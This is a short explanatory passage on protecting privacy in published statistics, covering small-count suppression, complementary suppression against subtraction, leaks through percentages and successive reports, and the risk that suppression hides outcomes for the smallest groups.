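Detailed tables can identify people. If a report shows that outreach teams visited one Asian woman under 25 in a small town, her neighbours may be able to work out who she is. Public bodies often hide counts below 5 or 10 for this reason, but hiding a single number may not be enough. Suppose a list has 200 women, of whom 140 are white, 42 Black, 15 Asian and 3 of mixed heritage. If the report hides only the 3, a reader can subtract the other groups from the total to find it. The agency must hide a second number or combine the mixed-heritage group with another.

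Percentages can reveal the same information, since "33% found housing" in a group of three means one person. Successive reports can too, if a running total rises from 15 to 16 in a month. The agency should check each new table against everything it has already published.

Suppression also hides results for the smallest groups, who may be the worst served. Combining several years of results can bring their counts above the limit. Until then, the auditor should see the full figures, and the report should list the groups whose results are suppressed and describe what the agency did to check on them.
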